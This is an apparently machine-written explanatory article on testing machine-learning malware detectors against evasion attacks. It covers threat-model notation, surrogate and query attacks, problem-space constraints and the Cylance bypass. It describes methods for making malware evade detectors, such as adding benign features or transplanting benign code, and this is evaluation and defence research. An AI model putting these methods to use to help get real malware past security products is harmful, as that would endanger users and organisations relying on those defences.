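# Testing malware classifier defences against attackers of different knowledge, capability and skill

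## How a learned malware detector works and how it is evaded

Malware is software written to do harm, such as by stealing data or locking a victim's files until the victim pays. Antivirus programs long relied on signatures, which are stored identifiers of known malicious files, and checked each new file against them. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes how malware writers vary their files quickly to escape signatures, and how most antivirus companies have turned to machine learning in response. A learned malware detector, or malware classifier, labels files malicious or benign using a model trained on labelled examples. It can catch malware that nobody has catalogued, but an attacker can evade it by changing a malicious file until the model labels it benign.

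Attackers differ in what they know about a detector, what they can change or query, and how well they use that knowledge and access. A defence that stops one attacker may fail against another, so a single figure for its effectiveness means little without knowing which attacker it was tested against.

### From a file to a verdict

Training needs labelled files, and the labels usually come from existing antivirus products. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled 3.2 million files in six formats and labelled them using VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded everything in between, so a model trained on this data gets no doubtful cases in training.

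A learned malware detector must first turn each file into a feature vector, a list of numbers that its model can process. Drebin, an Android detector from 2014 that researchers still use as a test case, does this simply enough to follow by hand. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. An Android app is a zipped archive containing a manifest and compiled code. The manifest declares information about the app, including the permissions it requests, such as permission to send text messages. The code contains API calls, which are requests to the operating system. Drebin searches both for strings such as permissions, API calls, hardware components and network addresses. Each string has its own position in the vector, set to 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. Demontis and colleagues found more than a million such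 strings in their collection and kept the 10,000 that best separated malware from benign apps.

During training the model gives each string a weight, broadly positive if the string points to malware and negative if it points to a benign app. The score of an app with feature vector x is then

f(x) = w · x + b

that is, the weights of all the strings present, added up, plus a constant b. Drebin labels the app malicious if the score reaches a threshold, here zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app asks for permission to send text messages (weight 1.2) and reads the phone's identity number (weight 0.6), that its other strings carry no weight, and that b is −0.5. The score is 1.3 and the verdict is "malicious".

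Detectors for Windows programs use different features. Joyce and colleagues introduced a version of the widely used EMBER features with their dataset. It describes each file with 2,568 numbers, which record how often each byte value occurs, how disordered the bytes are, whether any of 76 text patterns appear, and what the file's headers contain. Many of the models that use such vectors are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they also compute a score and compare it with a threshold.

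All of this is static analysis: the detector examines the file without running it. It therefore misses code that a program downloads or decrypts only once it is running. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records the program's behaviour for a model to classify. This takes far longer. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.26 seconds per file to extract static features and about 8.1 seconds to emulate the program. It also notes that dynamic analysis alone is often less accurate than static analysis. Sandboxes stop after a set time, and some malware detects them and delays its harmful actions. As far as outsiders can tell, commercial products check signatures first, then apply a static model, and keep dynamic analysis for files still in doubt.

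### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector is tested on 100 malicious and 1,000 benign files, and flags 92 of the malicious ones and 10 of the benign ones. Its detection rate, the share of malware it catches, is 92%. Its false positive rate, the share of benign files it wrongly flags, is 1%. With a lower threshold, the same model might catch 97 malicious files but wrongly flag 50 benign ones. If the threshold were low enough, the model would flag every file, malicious or benign, and be useless.

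A detection rate therefore means little without the matching false positive rate, so researchers compare detectors at a fixed false positive rate. Demontis and colleagues reported the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of malware caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of benign files are wrongly flagged. Ponte and colleagues tuned 37 versions of their detection system to roughly the same rate before comparing them. Fixing the rate matters even more in tests of defences, because a detector that flags more files of every kind is harder to evade, and researchers could otherwise mistake a lower threshold for a better defence.

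A false alarm rate of 1% can still mean many false alarms. In the Android collection used in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), one app in ten is malware. Out of 10,000 such apps, the detector above would catch 920 of the 1,000 malicious ones and raise false alarms on 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the need to keep both misses and false alarms very low among the particular difficulties of using machine learning in security.

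### Changing the file without breaking it

Evasion means changing a malicious file so that it still works but a trained detector labels it benign. In the invented example above, the attacker could add two strings that are common in benign apps, each with a weight of −0.7. The score would fall from 1.3 to −0.1 and the detector would label the app benign, though it would still send its text messages.

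Attacks of this kind first became famous with images. Aryal and colleagues reproduce the best-known case, in which a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda led an image classifier to label it a gibbon. An image classifier's inputs are the pixel values themselves. An attacker can change any of them slightly and still have an image, and the main restriction is that people should not notice the change.

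Feature extraction cannot be reversed, because many different programs give the same vector and some vectors match no working program. McFadden and colleagues call this the inverse mapping problem. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, the vectors of numbers a model reads, from the problem space, the real files from which a detector computes them. An attack that changes only the vector may produce one that no real file would give. An attacker can usually add a feature, since a program can carry code that never runs. Removing one is riskier, because the malware may need it. Demontis and colleagues point out that removing a permission from an app also disables the function that depends on it, and that Android closes an app whose code fails its integrity checks. Changes to a program need not be as small as changes to a photograph, although heavy editing is more likely to break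 the program and can leave traces.

Many published attacks have overstated how often altered malware still works. Most earlier studies of Android checked little more than whether the altered app installs and starts. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, ran original and altered apps on a real phone and compared the API calls that each one made. They tested 100 altered apps released by the developers of an earlier attack, ADE, and all 100 passed the installation test. They then ran 50 of these, of which 20 avoided runtime errors and only 8 still behaved like the originals. For another attack, AdvDroidZero, they multiplied the reported success rate by the share of apps that still worked, which lowered its best result against Drebin on one dataset from 84% to 48%. The 48% is an estimate from a sample of 50 apps, and Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, for which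 46 of 50 apps still worked. But the correction is surely in the right direction, because an altered app that no longer does any harm should not count as a successful evasion.

The evasion rate is the share of attacked files that the target labels benign, and papers differ in which files they count. In the earlier example, the detector caught 92 of 100 malicious files. If an attacker alters those 92 and gets 46 past the detector, the evasion rate is 50%. Counting all 100 files, including the 8 that the detector had already missed, raises the rate to 54%. If 10 of the 46 altered files no longer work and are not counted as evasions, the rate falls to 39% of the original 92. McFadden and colleagues counted only malware that every detector in the comparison had caught before the attack, so that ordinary misses would not be counted as evasions. Such misses are fairly common. Joyce and colleagues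 collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first.

### Surrogates and queries

An attacker who cannot look inside a detector can build a surrogate (or substitute) model of it. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters files until the surrogate labels them benign, then tries them on the detector. This works to the extent that the two models separate malicious from benign files in similar ways.

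In a query attack, the attacker submits an altered file to the target detector, uses the result to alter the file again, and repeats this until the file passes or the query budget (the maximum number of submissions allowed) runs out. Some detectors return only a label, while others also return a score, which lets the attacker see that a change helped even when the label stayed the same.

An attacker can combine surrogates with queries to the target. McFadden and colleagues trained an attack program on surrogates of the same type as the target, with the same features but different training files. Without queries to the target, 59.4% of the files that had passed the surrogate also passed the target. When the program could query the target up to twenty times per file, receiving only a label each time, 96.6% passed.

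### Knowledge, capability and skill

Attacker knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target's training data, features, learning algorithm, parameters and other components. It can be zero, limited or perfect, which roughly matches what many papers call black-box, grey-box and white-box, though the meaning of these labels varies. Attacker capability covers the changes and queries the attacker can make and the access they have to the system. Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge and capability as separate dimensions and count querying as a capability, so an attacker may know nothing about how a detector works and still have extensive access to its outputs.

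Attacker skill is how well an attacker uses a given level of knowledge and capability to produce evasive files. Their classification does not treat it as a separate dimension. A threat model states the assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, but it normally leaves out skill too. The tester then sets the level of skill implicitly by choosing an attack program.

McFadden and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the attacker's capability. They hardened seven Android detectors by adversarial training, which means retraining a detector on evasive files with their correct labels. The attacker had perfect knowledge of the hardened detectors and altered malware by transplanting code fragments from benign apps. With the same half of the available fragments that the researchers had used for hardening, the attacker evaded the detectors 8.7% of the time on average. The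 researchers then added the other half in steps, and the average rose to 91.3% with the full set. A test with the first half alone would therefore have suggested that the defence stopped most attacks. The added fragments gave the attacker more choice but were also new to the detectors, so the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

To test the effect of skill, the same researchers compared two attackers who could make the same changes, received only labels and had twenty queries per file. One chose its changes and when to query at random. The other had learned to make both choices through reinforcement learning on a surrogate. The random attacker evaded the target 62.6% of the time, using an average of 10.0 queries per file, and the trained one 96.6% of the time, using 3.6. A good part of the success therefore came from the available changes themselves, since they usually worked even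 when chosen at random. These figures are averages over seven detectors under conditions that favour the attacker, because the surrogate was of the same type as the target. Across all pairings of surrogate and target, including very dissimilar ones, the gap narrowed, with evasion rates of 59.4% for the random attacker and 78.8% for the trained one.

The averages also don't show how widely the detectors differ. A test using only the random attacker would overstate the advantage of DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. The random attacker evaded DRMD 16.8% of the time and the next most resistant of the seven detectors 54.3% of the time. The trained attacker evaded DRMD 90.2% of the time, about three percentage points less often than the runner-up.

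## Setting what the attacker knows

Anyone testing a defence has to decide what the attacker knows before running an attack, because this determines whether the attacker needs a surrogate and how good that surrogate can be. A phrase such as "limited knowledge" is too vague, because it could describe an attacker who has the detector's training files but has never seen its features, or one who knows every feature but has none of the files. Researchers therefore divide the detector into components and state what the attacker knows about each.

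### Data, features and classifier

In their study of Drebin, Demontis and colleagues used three components. D is the training data, meaning the files and their labels. X is the feature space, including how the detector extracts features from a file and which ones it keeps. The classifier, f, covers the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, which in Drebin are the weights w and the constant b. The attacker's knowledge is then a vector, θ, and a hat over a component means that the attacker has only an estimate of it:

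- Zero knowledge is θ =, an empty vector.
- Limited knowledge is θ = (D̂, X, f̂). The attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm, has collected other files to stand in for the training data, and has trained a surrogate model on them.
- Perfect knowledge is θ = (D, X, f).

Other combinations are possible. One of the Drebin attackers was (D̂, X), with the features and a collection of files but no surrogate.

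The hats matter because the attacker plans with the estimates. Against a detector like Drebin, the attacker looks for the altered file z′ that minimises

f̂(Φ(z′)) = ŵ · x′

where Φ is the feature extraction step, x′ is the vector it produces from the altered file, and ŵ holds the estimated weights (the constant b makes no difference to which file scores lowest). Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harmless string has a true weight of −0.7 and another −0.1, and that the surrogate has them the wrong way round. The attacker adds the second string first, expecting the score to drop by 0.7, and it drops by 0.1. They will need more changes than someone who knows w. Demontis and colleagues expect better knowledge to reduce the number of changes for this reason. They doubt that attackers often have perfect knowledge, but use it to find the most damage that an attack could do.

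A hat in this notation does not show how good the estimate is, so a surrogate trained on a thousand files and one trained on a million both appear as f̂. Every Drebin attacker who knew anything about the system also knew X exactly, whereas security companies often rely on keeping some features secret.

### Four dimensions of partial knowledge

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposed a finer description, made up of Features, Algorithms, Instances and Leverage (FAIL). Features are those the attacker can read, Algorithms covers the learning method they use in place of the real one, Instances are the labelled training examples they have, and Leverage is the set of features they can modify. Leverage is a capability in the terms used so far, but it belongs in the same description because the features an attacker can read may differ from those they can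 change. They may unknowingly alter a secret feature, and a feature they can read but not change may cancel out the effect of their changes.

Suciu and colleagues list questions for the test's designer on each dimension. They say fixed labels badly describe some targets, such as a commercial malware detector with a public architecture, private training data and a mix of known and undisclosed features. The table shows the four dimensions for an imagined product of this kind, with invented numbers.

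| Dimension | Questions | Answers for the imagined detector |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features could the vendor keep secret? Can the attacker get their exact values? | The detector uses 2,000 features. The attacker can compute 1,600 from the file by a documented method. The other 400 come from the vendor's servers and include the file's reputation, based on how many customers have it. |
| Algorithms | Does the attacker know the type of model, the training algorithm, the parameters? | The vendor has published the design of its neural network, but not the training settings or the weights. |
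| Instances | Does the attacker have all of the training set, or part of it? Is what they have enough to train a good model? | The vendor trained on 50 million files from customers' machines. The attacker has none of these, but has 300,000 files from public collections. |
| Leverage | Which features can the attacker modify, and with what side effects? | The attacker can change 1,200 of the 1,600 known features. They cannot set a file's reputation, but any altered file is new to the vendor and starts without one. |

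The earlier notation describes this attacker as (D̂, X̂, f̂), but it describes someone with fifty files and a rough guess at the features the same way. The table also specifies the surrogate the tester needs, which has the published design and is trained on 300,000 outside files using 1,600 features. The tester then tries the files that get past the surrogate on the full detector. To see what the secret features contribute, the tester can repeat the test with a surrogate that uses all 2,000 features, keeping the other rows of the table unchanged.

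Suciu and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on Drebin, but for poisoning rather than evasion. In poisoning, the attacker plants files in the training data so that the detector learns to let a particular malicious app through. With full knowledge, 50% of their 1,717 attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 12% when the attacker could read only 60% of the features, and to 3% with 20% of the features. Not knowing the algorithm lowered the rate less. It was 33% when the attacker used a different training method for the same kind of linear model, and 35% when the attacker knew the method but not its settings. With a tenth of the training files, the rate was 27%. Hiding features looks like the better protection, although using a different method to train the same kind of model is a fairly mild form of ignorance.

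Their evasion experiments used a classifier of handwritten digits. An attacker with the model itself succeeded 80% of the time. Success fell to 3% or 7% if the attacker's copies of the images lacked the outer border, depending on the border's width. It was 10% when the surrogate had one layer fewer than the target, 20% when its layers were narrower, and 18% when it had the same design but only 70% of the training images. The attacker would not have noticed these failures, because between 67% and 99% of the attacks worked on the surrogate. A tester who reports success on the surrogate can therefore overstate the threat several times.

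These figures fall sharply as soon as the attacker loses the exact model, which is somewhat at odds with treating knowledge as a matter of degree. Earlier work on the same attack had found success rates above 80% for surrogates with different designs. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier researchers had generated the attacker's training data, which brought the surrogate closer to the target. If they are right, how a tester simulates partial knowledge can matter as much as the amount of knowledge. More knowledge did not always help, either. In a poisoning test on photographs, an attacker with 45,000 training images succeeded against 69% of the targets and one with 50,000 against 62%. With 100 targets that difference could be chance, but it does not support the assumption that success must rise with knowledge.

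The same dimensions are useful for assessing other people's tests. For each published attack, Suciu and colleagues ask whether the threat model limits a dimension and whether the experiments then vary it. For each defence, they ask whether it works by keeping something secret or by making the attack harder. One defence against poisoning, for example, assumed a secret training set. Its developers had not tested it against attackers who knew enough about everything else, and an attack that used no knowledge of that set still got past it.

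### What the box labels leave out

Of the three box labels, "white-box" is used fairly consistently, usually to mean that the attacker has access to the model itself. "Grey-box" can mean almost anything short of that, as four evaluations of malware detectors show.

In the evaluation of StratDef, a defence that switches between several models, the grey-box attacker has the training data and the features, but not the models. *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues, 2021) gives its grey-box attacker only the features, without even the detector's verdicts. In 2021 the antivirus company Kaspersky tested a neural network similar to the one in its own products, and defined white-box, grey-box and black-box by where the computing happens. Its white-box attacker can extract the model from software on a customer's machine. In its grey-box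 case, that software computes the features and sends them to the company's servers, which return a verdict. In the black-box case, the servers also compute the features, and the attacker cannot see how.

The most recent of the four is Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*. Karbab's detector, MAGMA, retrieves known malicious functions similar to those in a program and asks several copies of a language model to judge them. The grey-box attacker knows this architecture and can submit files to get a label and a confidence score, but has no access to the weights, the prompts or the collection of malicious functions.

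| Evaluation | What the grey-box attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| StratDef | Training data, features | Models |
| Boutsikas and colleagues | Features and how to prepare them | Algorithm, training data, verdicts |
| Kaspersky | Feature extraction, verdicts on any file | Model |
| Karbab | Architecture, verdicts and scores | Weights, prompts, collection of malicious functions |

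The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" do not rank attackers by strength. Boutsikas and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as one who sees the detector's output labels and knows nothing else about it. Their grey-box attacker knows more about the features but cannot see the output labels, because, they reason, outsiders may never see the verdicts of a detector used inside an organisation. Which of the two is more dangerous depends on the detector. The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers. Suciu and colleagues point to one paper whose black-box attacker knows the whole feature representation and another whose black-box attacker has only the raw files.

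Attacks with the same label can also have very different results. Boutsikas and colleagues trained a decision tree as the surrogate for a neural network and searched for changes that would get malware past the tree. They found such changes for 52% of the malware. Of those altered samples, 8.8% also got past the neural network, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen changes. Kaspersky's surrogates were neural networks like the target, but with different layers and training files. Its white-box attack had let about 89% of malicious files evade detection, and its grey-box attack using the surrogates did about as well, sometimes better, though it took more steps.

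Knowledge alone does not explain the gap between these two results, and the label "grey-box" omits details needed to compare them. Kaspersky's attacker could obtain verdicts to label the surrogate's training files, and the surrogates resembled the target more closely. The company had set its threshold to allow one false alarm in 100,000 benign files. At that setting the network caught only about 60% of malware even without an attack, so much of the malware it caught may have scored close to the threshold. Both teams changed feature values under rules meant to keep the files realistic, but neither showed that the altered malware still ran.

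The US terminology guide that Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025 reduces the problem but does not remove it. A presentation by Vassilev divides attacker knowledge into the usual white, grey and black boxes, and three categories cannot record which of half a dozen components an attacker has. However, the guide counts querying as a capability, so the disagreement over whether a grey-box attacker sees verdicts is about capability rather than knowledge. A tester who follows the guide would state query access separately from knowledge.

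A tester can keep the box label as a summary if the component list appears with it. The list also has to fit the detector. MAGMA's prompts arguably belong to f, and its collection of malicious functions partly resembles D, but naming both is clearer than forcing them into a vector designed for Drebin. A product that passes files through several models needs an entry for each model.

### How attackers learn about a detector

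MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US research organisation, lists several ways outsiders obtain such knowledge. The easiest is to read what companies publish about their methods, since their papers, patents, talks and blog posts often give enough detail to copy them. Many companies also start from a public model architecture and train it further on private data. An attacker who identifies the architecture knows much of what the table's Algorithms row covers without using the product, and public datasets can supply part of the Instances row.

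Attackers can learn more from software on users' machines. Anyone who can install a security product can study how it computes its features, and if the model runs locally, they may be able to extract the model too. Moving the model to the vendor's servers protects the weights but usually leaves the feature extraction exposed. According to Kaspersky, vendors accept this because laws restrict what they may collect from a user's machine, and because sending whole files would use too much bandwidth. Kaspersky's grey-box result suggests that hiding the weights does little to stop an attacker who has the features and can get verdicts.

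An attacker can also learn about a model through an accidental leak or an ordinary break-in. MITRE describes an exercise in which Microsoft's security testers used a valid account to enter the company's network, found the model file and training data for an internal service, and copied both. In another case, a misconfigured server let a researcher into the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face recognition company. The repository gave access to further stored data, and MITRE notes that an attacker could have taken training data the same way. Neither system was a malware detector, but these routes don't depend on what the model does.

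An attacker who can query a classifier repeatedly can learn how it behaves. In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that ProofPoint's email filter left its model's scores in the headers of the messages it processed. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model on them. They then used the copy to work out which emails the real filter would rate as safe. The queries had given them a working f̂, although they had started with no estimate of any part of the system. A threat model that allows queries should therefore say whether the knowledge it lists is what the attacker has before making any queries or what they have when the attack begins.

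### The Cylance case

The best-documented example for a malware detector is CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered it. They had access to the product and, by their own description, no expertise in machine learning.

They learned from patents and public talks that the product combined several models. Its detailed log showed each file's score. The installed software contained the model, encrypted but with everything they needed to use it, so they could score files on their own computers as often as they liked. They found that the model used 7,000 features, many of which depended on the strings in a file. They also found a short list of kinds of program for which the vendor overrode the main model. One entry was a video game, which led them to discover that the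 main model treated strings from that game as very strong evidence that a file was benign. Malware containing those strings received nearly the best possible score.

Skylight Cyber had X and f but not D, the training data. This falls short of perfect knowledge as Demontis and colleagues define it. Lacking D made little difference, though, because an attacker who holds the finished model can measure the effect of a change directly. Suciu and colleagues likewise mark knowledge of the training data as irrelevant to a well-known attack on image classifiers.

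The researchers' own account does not support MITRE's explanation that the bypass worked because the second mechanism overrode the first. They considered imitating a program on the exceptions list but gave up the idea because a match depended on thousands of features, some very hard to change. The list was only a clue to the bias in the main model, so deleting the exceptions would not have fixed that bias.

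The parties also disagreed about how well the bypass worked. Skylight Cyber reported success with all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50%. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component in certain circumstances. CERT/CC thought the difference between the rates hardly mattered, because an attacker would need little effort at either one. Discovering the flaw took considerable reverse engineering, but once it was public, unsophisticated attackers could use it on any program they had.

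Skylight Cyber disclosed the bypass on 18 July 2019, and BlackBerry released a patch on 21 July. BlackBerry added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In early August, a government alert, CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), directed users to the patch. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber released the list of strings and reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. BlackBerry had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check this.

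CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough ways to evade detection. It also thought the same approach would probably expose usable features in other vendors' products. It inferred this largely from neural networks that process images, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would limit attackers. Kaspersky published some evidence two years later. Its researchers, who had full knowledge of the company's own network, stopped the network from detecting 80% of malicious files by changing only the string features.

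## Setting what the attacker can change and query

The attacker in Kaspersky's last test knew everything about the network but could change only the strings in a file. With different permitted changes, an attacker with the same knowledge might have got more or fewer files past it. A tester therefore has to specify capability separately from knowledge, most clearly by listing the changes the attacker can make to a file, the answers they can get from the detector, and any influence they have over its training.

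McFadden and colleagues call the changes an attacker may make a capability set, and separate it from the strategy for choosing among them. For Drebin, the set contained 3,143 code fragments from benign apps. Every attack they compared chose from the same fragments, so none could achieve a higher evasion rate by having better fragments to choose from.

*MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists eight actions for altering Windows programs. They include appending bytes to the file, adding or renaming a section (one of the blocks that make up a Windows program) and replacing instructions with equivalent ones. Most of the actions come from an earlier tool, Gym-Malware, but Song, Li and colleagues rewrote the code that carries them out. They applied single actions to 50 malware samples with each version and ran the results in a sandbox. Only 37% of the files altered by the earlier tool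 still behaved like the originals, against 96% with the new code. The two tools have nearly the same actions, so a list is weak evidence of what an attacker can do until someone has checked that the actions work.

### Adding and removing features

Demontis and colleagues tested Drebin against an attacker who could add any feature and a stronger one who could also remove features from the app's code. Adding features is usually safer than removing them, because an extra permission doesn't affect what the app already does and added code never has to run. A detector could ignore unused code by analysing only the code that the program can reach. The attacker would then have to change code that does run, which is more likely to break the app.

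Removing a feature normally means hiding something the malware still needs. An attacker can encrypt a network address and have the app decrypt it at runtime. Hiding an API call is harder, because the code that hides it may contain other calls that look suspicious.

Drebin sorts its strings into eight groups. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) sets out which groups an attacker can change, and its rules differ from those of Demontis and colleagues for two of them.

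| Source | Feature group | Can the attacker add? | Can the attacker remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | Yes | No |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | Yes | No |
| Manifest | Application components (screens, background services) | Yes | Disputed |
| Manifest | Filtered intents (requests the app responds to) | Yes | No |
| Code | Restricted API calls | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Used permissions | Disputed | Disputed |
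| Code | Suspicious API calls | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Network addresses | Yes | Yes |

Rashid and Such let the attacker remove application components, which in practice means renaming them. Demontis and colleagues accept that some renaming is possible but consider it hard to automate, because the names in the manifest and the code must still match, and their attacker removes nothing from the manifest. This difference could matter a good deal, since application components made up 41.4% of the changes in the attacks that Rashid and Such generated, and network addresses another 54.7%. How much it matters depends on how many of the component changes were removals.

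Used permissions are those the code exercises. Demontis and colleagues let the attacker set them like any other feature, while Rashid and Such forbid any change because these permissions depend on other feature groups. Neither rule is quite realistic, because adding an API call that needs a permission should also change the used permission.

Rashid and Such also tested a Windows dataset, SLEIPNIR, in which an attacker can only add features. Under the heaviest attack, the best version of their defence correctly classified 100% of the Windows files and 52.6% of the Android ones. They attribute the difference to the attacker having fewer possible changes on SLEIPNIR, which is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in platform and features. Undefended models did only marginally better on the Windows data than on the Android data, so restricting the attacker to adding features did not by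 itself protect a detector.

### One change, several features

A test on feature vectors can flip one feature and leave the rest alone, but a change to a real file seldom affects only one feature. In an example from Scano and colleagues, an attacker who wants to add a single web address to an app by transplanting code from a benign one may end up adding several strings. The address sits inside a class, a unit of code, from an advertising library. The whole class is copied with it, including a call that sets up web requests. The transplanting tool also adds a stand-in for Android's telephony class because the new code refers to it.

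Song and colleagues tabulated such effects for their Windows actions. For instance, adding a section changes the file's hash (a short value computed from its contents), the number of sections and the distribution of byte values. They used the table to work out why an evasion had succeeded. If adding a section got a file past a detector, they tried appending a single byte instead, which changes only the hash. If that also worked, the detector had been relying on the hash. If not, they tried the next smallest change.

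Adding content to a file can lower a feature's value. Suppose a file contains 1,000 bytes of readable text and 200 of them, or 20%, are the letter "e". An attacker who adds another 1,000 bytes of text without that letter halves its share to 10% without removing anything. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, criticise the byte histograms in the EMBER features for this reason. They also describe how replacing one Windows API call with an equivalent one changes two features at once, lowering the count of the old call by one and raising the count of the new call by one.

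### What a real file has to satisfy

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues set out four kinds of constraint on attacks that change real files, and built an attack on Drebin to satisfy them.

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. In their attack, these were limited to adding code from benign apps.
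- Preserved semantics means that the altered file still does what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the researchers define this by a set of tests on which both must give the same result. They placed the added code behind conditions that are never true, so that it would not run.
- Plausibility means that the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it. They used code from real apps and allowed each transplanted piece to bring at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.
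- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive whatever happens to the file before the model reads it. A program that strips out unreachable code would undo a careless version of this attack, so they disguised the conditions to make the code look reachable.

Meeting these constraints often alters features that the attacker did not set out to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If x is the original vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the altered file has the vector

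x′ = x + δ + η

In the invented Drebin example from earlier, an app scored 1.3, and the attacker lowered the score to −0.1 by adding two benign strings worth −0.7 each. Suppose each string comes in a piece of code that also contains a suspicious string worth 0.3. Each piece then lowers the score by only 0.4, so two pieces leave it at 0.5, and the attacker needs four to get below zero. Side effects can also help the attacker if the extra strings look benign.

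Feature-space tests can overstate the threat, partly because they ignore the side-effect features η. The real file nearest to the evasive vector may get a higher malware score than the vector itself. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the vector also gets past the detector. Such a change does not by itself guarantee a real attack. It does if the attacker can turn every permitted vector into a valid file, which is roughly true of images but seldom true of programs.

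The same proof explains how a feature-space test can understate the threat. The test rules out a real attack only if it permits every change a real attacker could make and its search misses nothing. It can therefore miss real attacks if it forbids removing features that the attacker can hide, or if its search program is weak.

Many tests fall between the two spaces. Rashid and Such generated attacks on vectors, reversed any change their rules forbade, and checked that the result still got past the surrogate. This prevents some impossible changes but produces no file to run. McFadden and colleagues came closer to real files, because every change in their tests represented a real code fragment whose effects they had computed beforehand. They still ran the attacks on vectors, so their evasion rates apply to real files only if each transplant works and has the expected effects. Pierazzi and colleagues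 warn that the same code can have different side effects in different programs, and Scano and colleagues found that transplanting code often breaks apps.

That criticism also applies to the original attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. They reported evading Drebin with 100% of the malware it had detected, but left out apps that crashed the transplanting tool. They checked only that the remaining apps installed and started, and Scano and colleagues think few of those would keep their full behaviour.

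### Limiting the number or the kind of changes

Many malware studies borrowed a limit on the size of a change from image research, and measured size by the number of features the attacker had to change. Demontis and colleagues did so when they designed Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin. It caps the weight of each feature, so an attacker must change more features to move the score. They argued that an attacker may be unable to make many changes without damaging the malware.

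Pierazzi and colleagues found that this measure overestimated Sec-SVM's protection. Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 feature changes on average, so it would have looked very safe under the 20-change limit used in one earlier attack. But their own attack evaded both Sec-SVM and standard Drebin with every app the tool could process, because each transplanted piece of code brings many features with it. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app, and the altered apps were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded standard Drebin.

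Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch on Windows. Changing one byte got 33 of 1,000 malware samples past the static scanner of one commercial antivirus product, 32 past another and 3 past a third. Two research models, MalConv and EMBER, were not vulnerable to such small changes, but when the attacker could change as much as they liked, both were easier to evade than any of the products.

Gimenez and colleagues define capability entirely by the kinds of change. M is the set of transformations available to the attacker, and

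P ≤ₘ P′

means that the attacker can turn program P into P′ with transformations from M, using as many as they like. With score f, feature extraction Φ and threshold τ, a detector is robust against this attacker if, for every such pair,

f(Φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(Φ(P′)) ≥ τ

In other words, once the detector flags a program, it must flag everything the attacker could turn it into. The attacker may be unable to reverse a change. Ready-made tools can add a section to a finished program, but removing one of the system functions it imports requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its developer may not have. In that case, the developer and the customer have different sets M, even if they attack the same detector with the same file.

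This fits malware better than a count of features, because the victim never looks at the bytes. However, the guarantee covers only M, so it does not apply if someone releases a tool that makes a new kind of change. ERDALT, the defence that Gimenez and colleagues build on this definition, must learn M from examples of attacks, so it depends on which examples it gets.

Some attackers have reason to keep changes few. In *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attack detectors that read the sequence of system calls a program makes while running. Their attacker has the source code and may insert calls but not delete or replace any. The order of calls also matters, since closing a file before reading it causes an error. The researchers try to keep insertions few because a sequence padded with harmless calls may itself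 arouse suspicion. They measure insertions as a share of the original sequence, so adding three calls to a sequence of four is a change of 75%. A tester can likewise fix the kinds of change first, then add a numerical limit where a person or another part of the system would notice too many changes.

### What the detector answers

A score gives an attacker more information than a label, but it does not always make the attack more successful. Song and colleagues tested a rival attack that can use either scores or labels against MalConv and EMBER, and found that using scores left its evasion rates about the same or sometimes lowered them. McFadden and colleagues tested AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, which are designed to follow the target's scores, with access only to its labels, so the attacks had to follow a surrogate's scores instead. Across all pairings of surrogate and target, AdvDroidZero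 evaded detection 61.5% of the time and EvadeDroid 56.6%, about as often as the random attacker described earlier (59.4%). An evasion rate measured with scores may therefore be a poor guide to how often an attack would evade a product that returns only labels.

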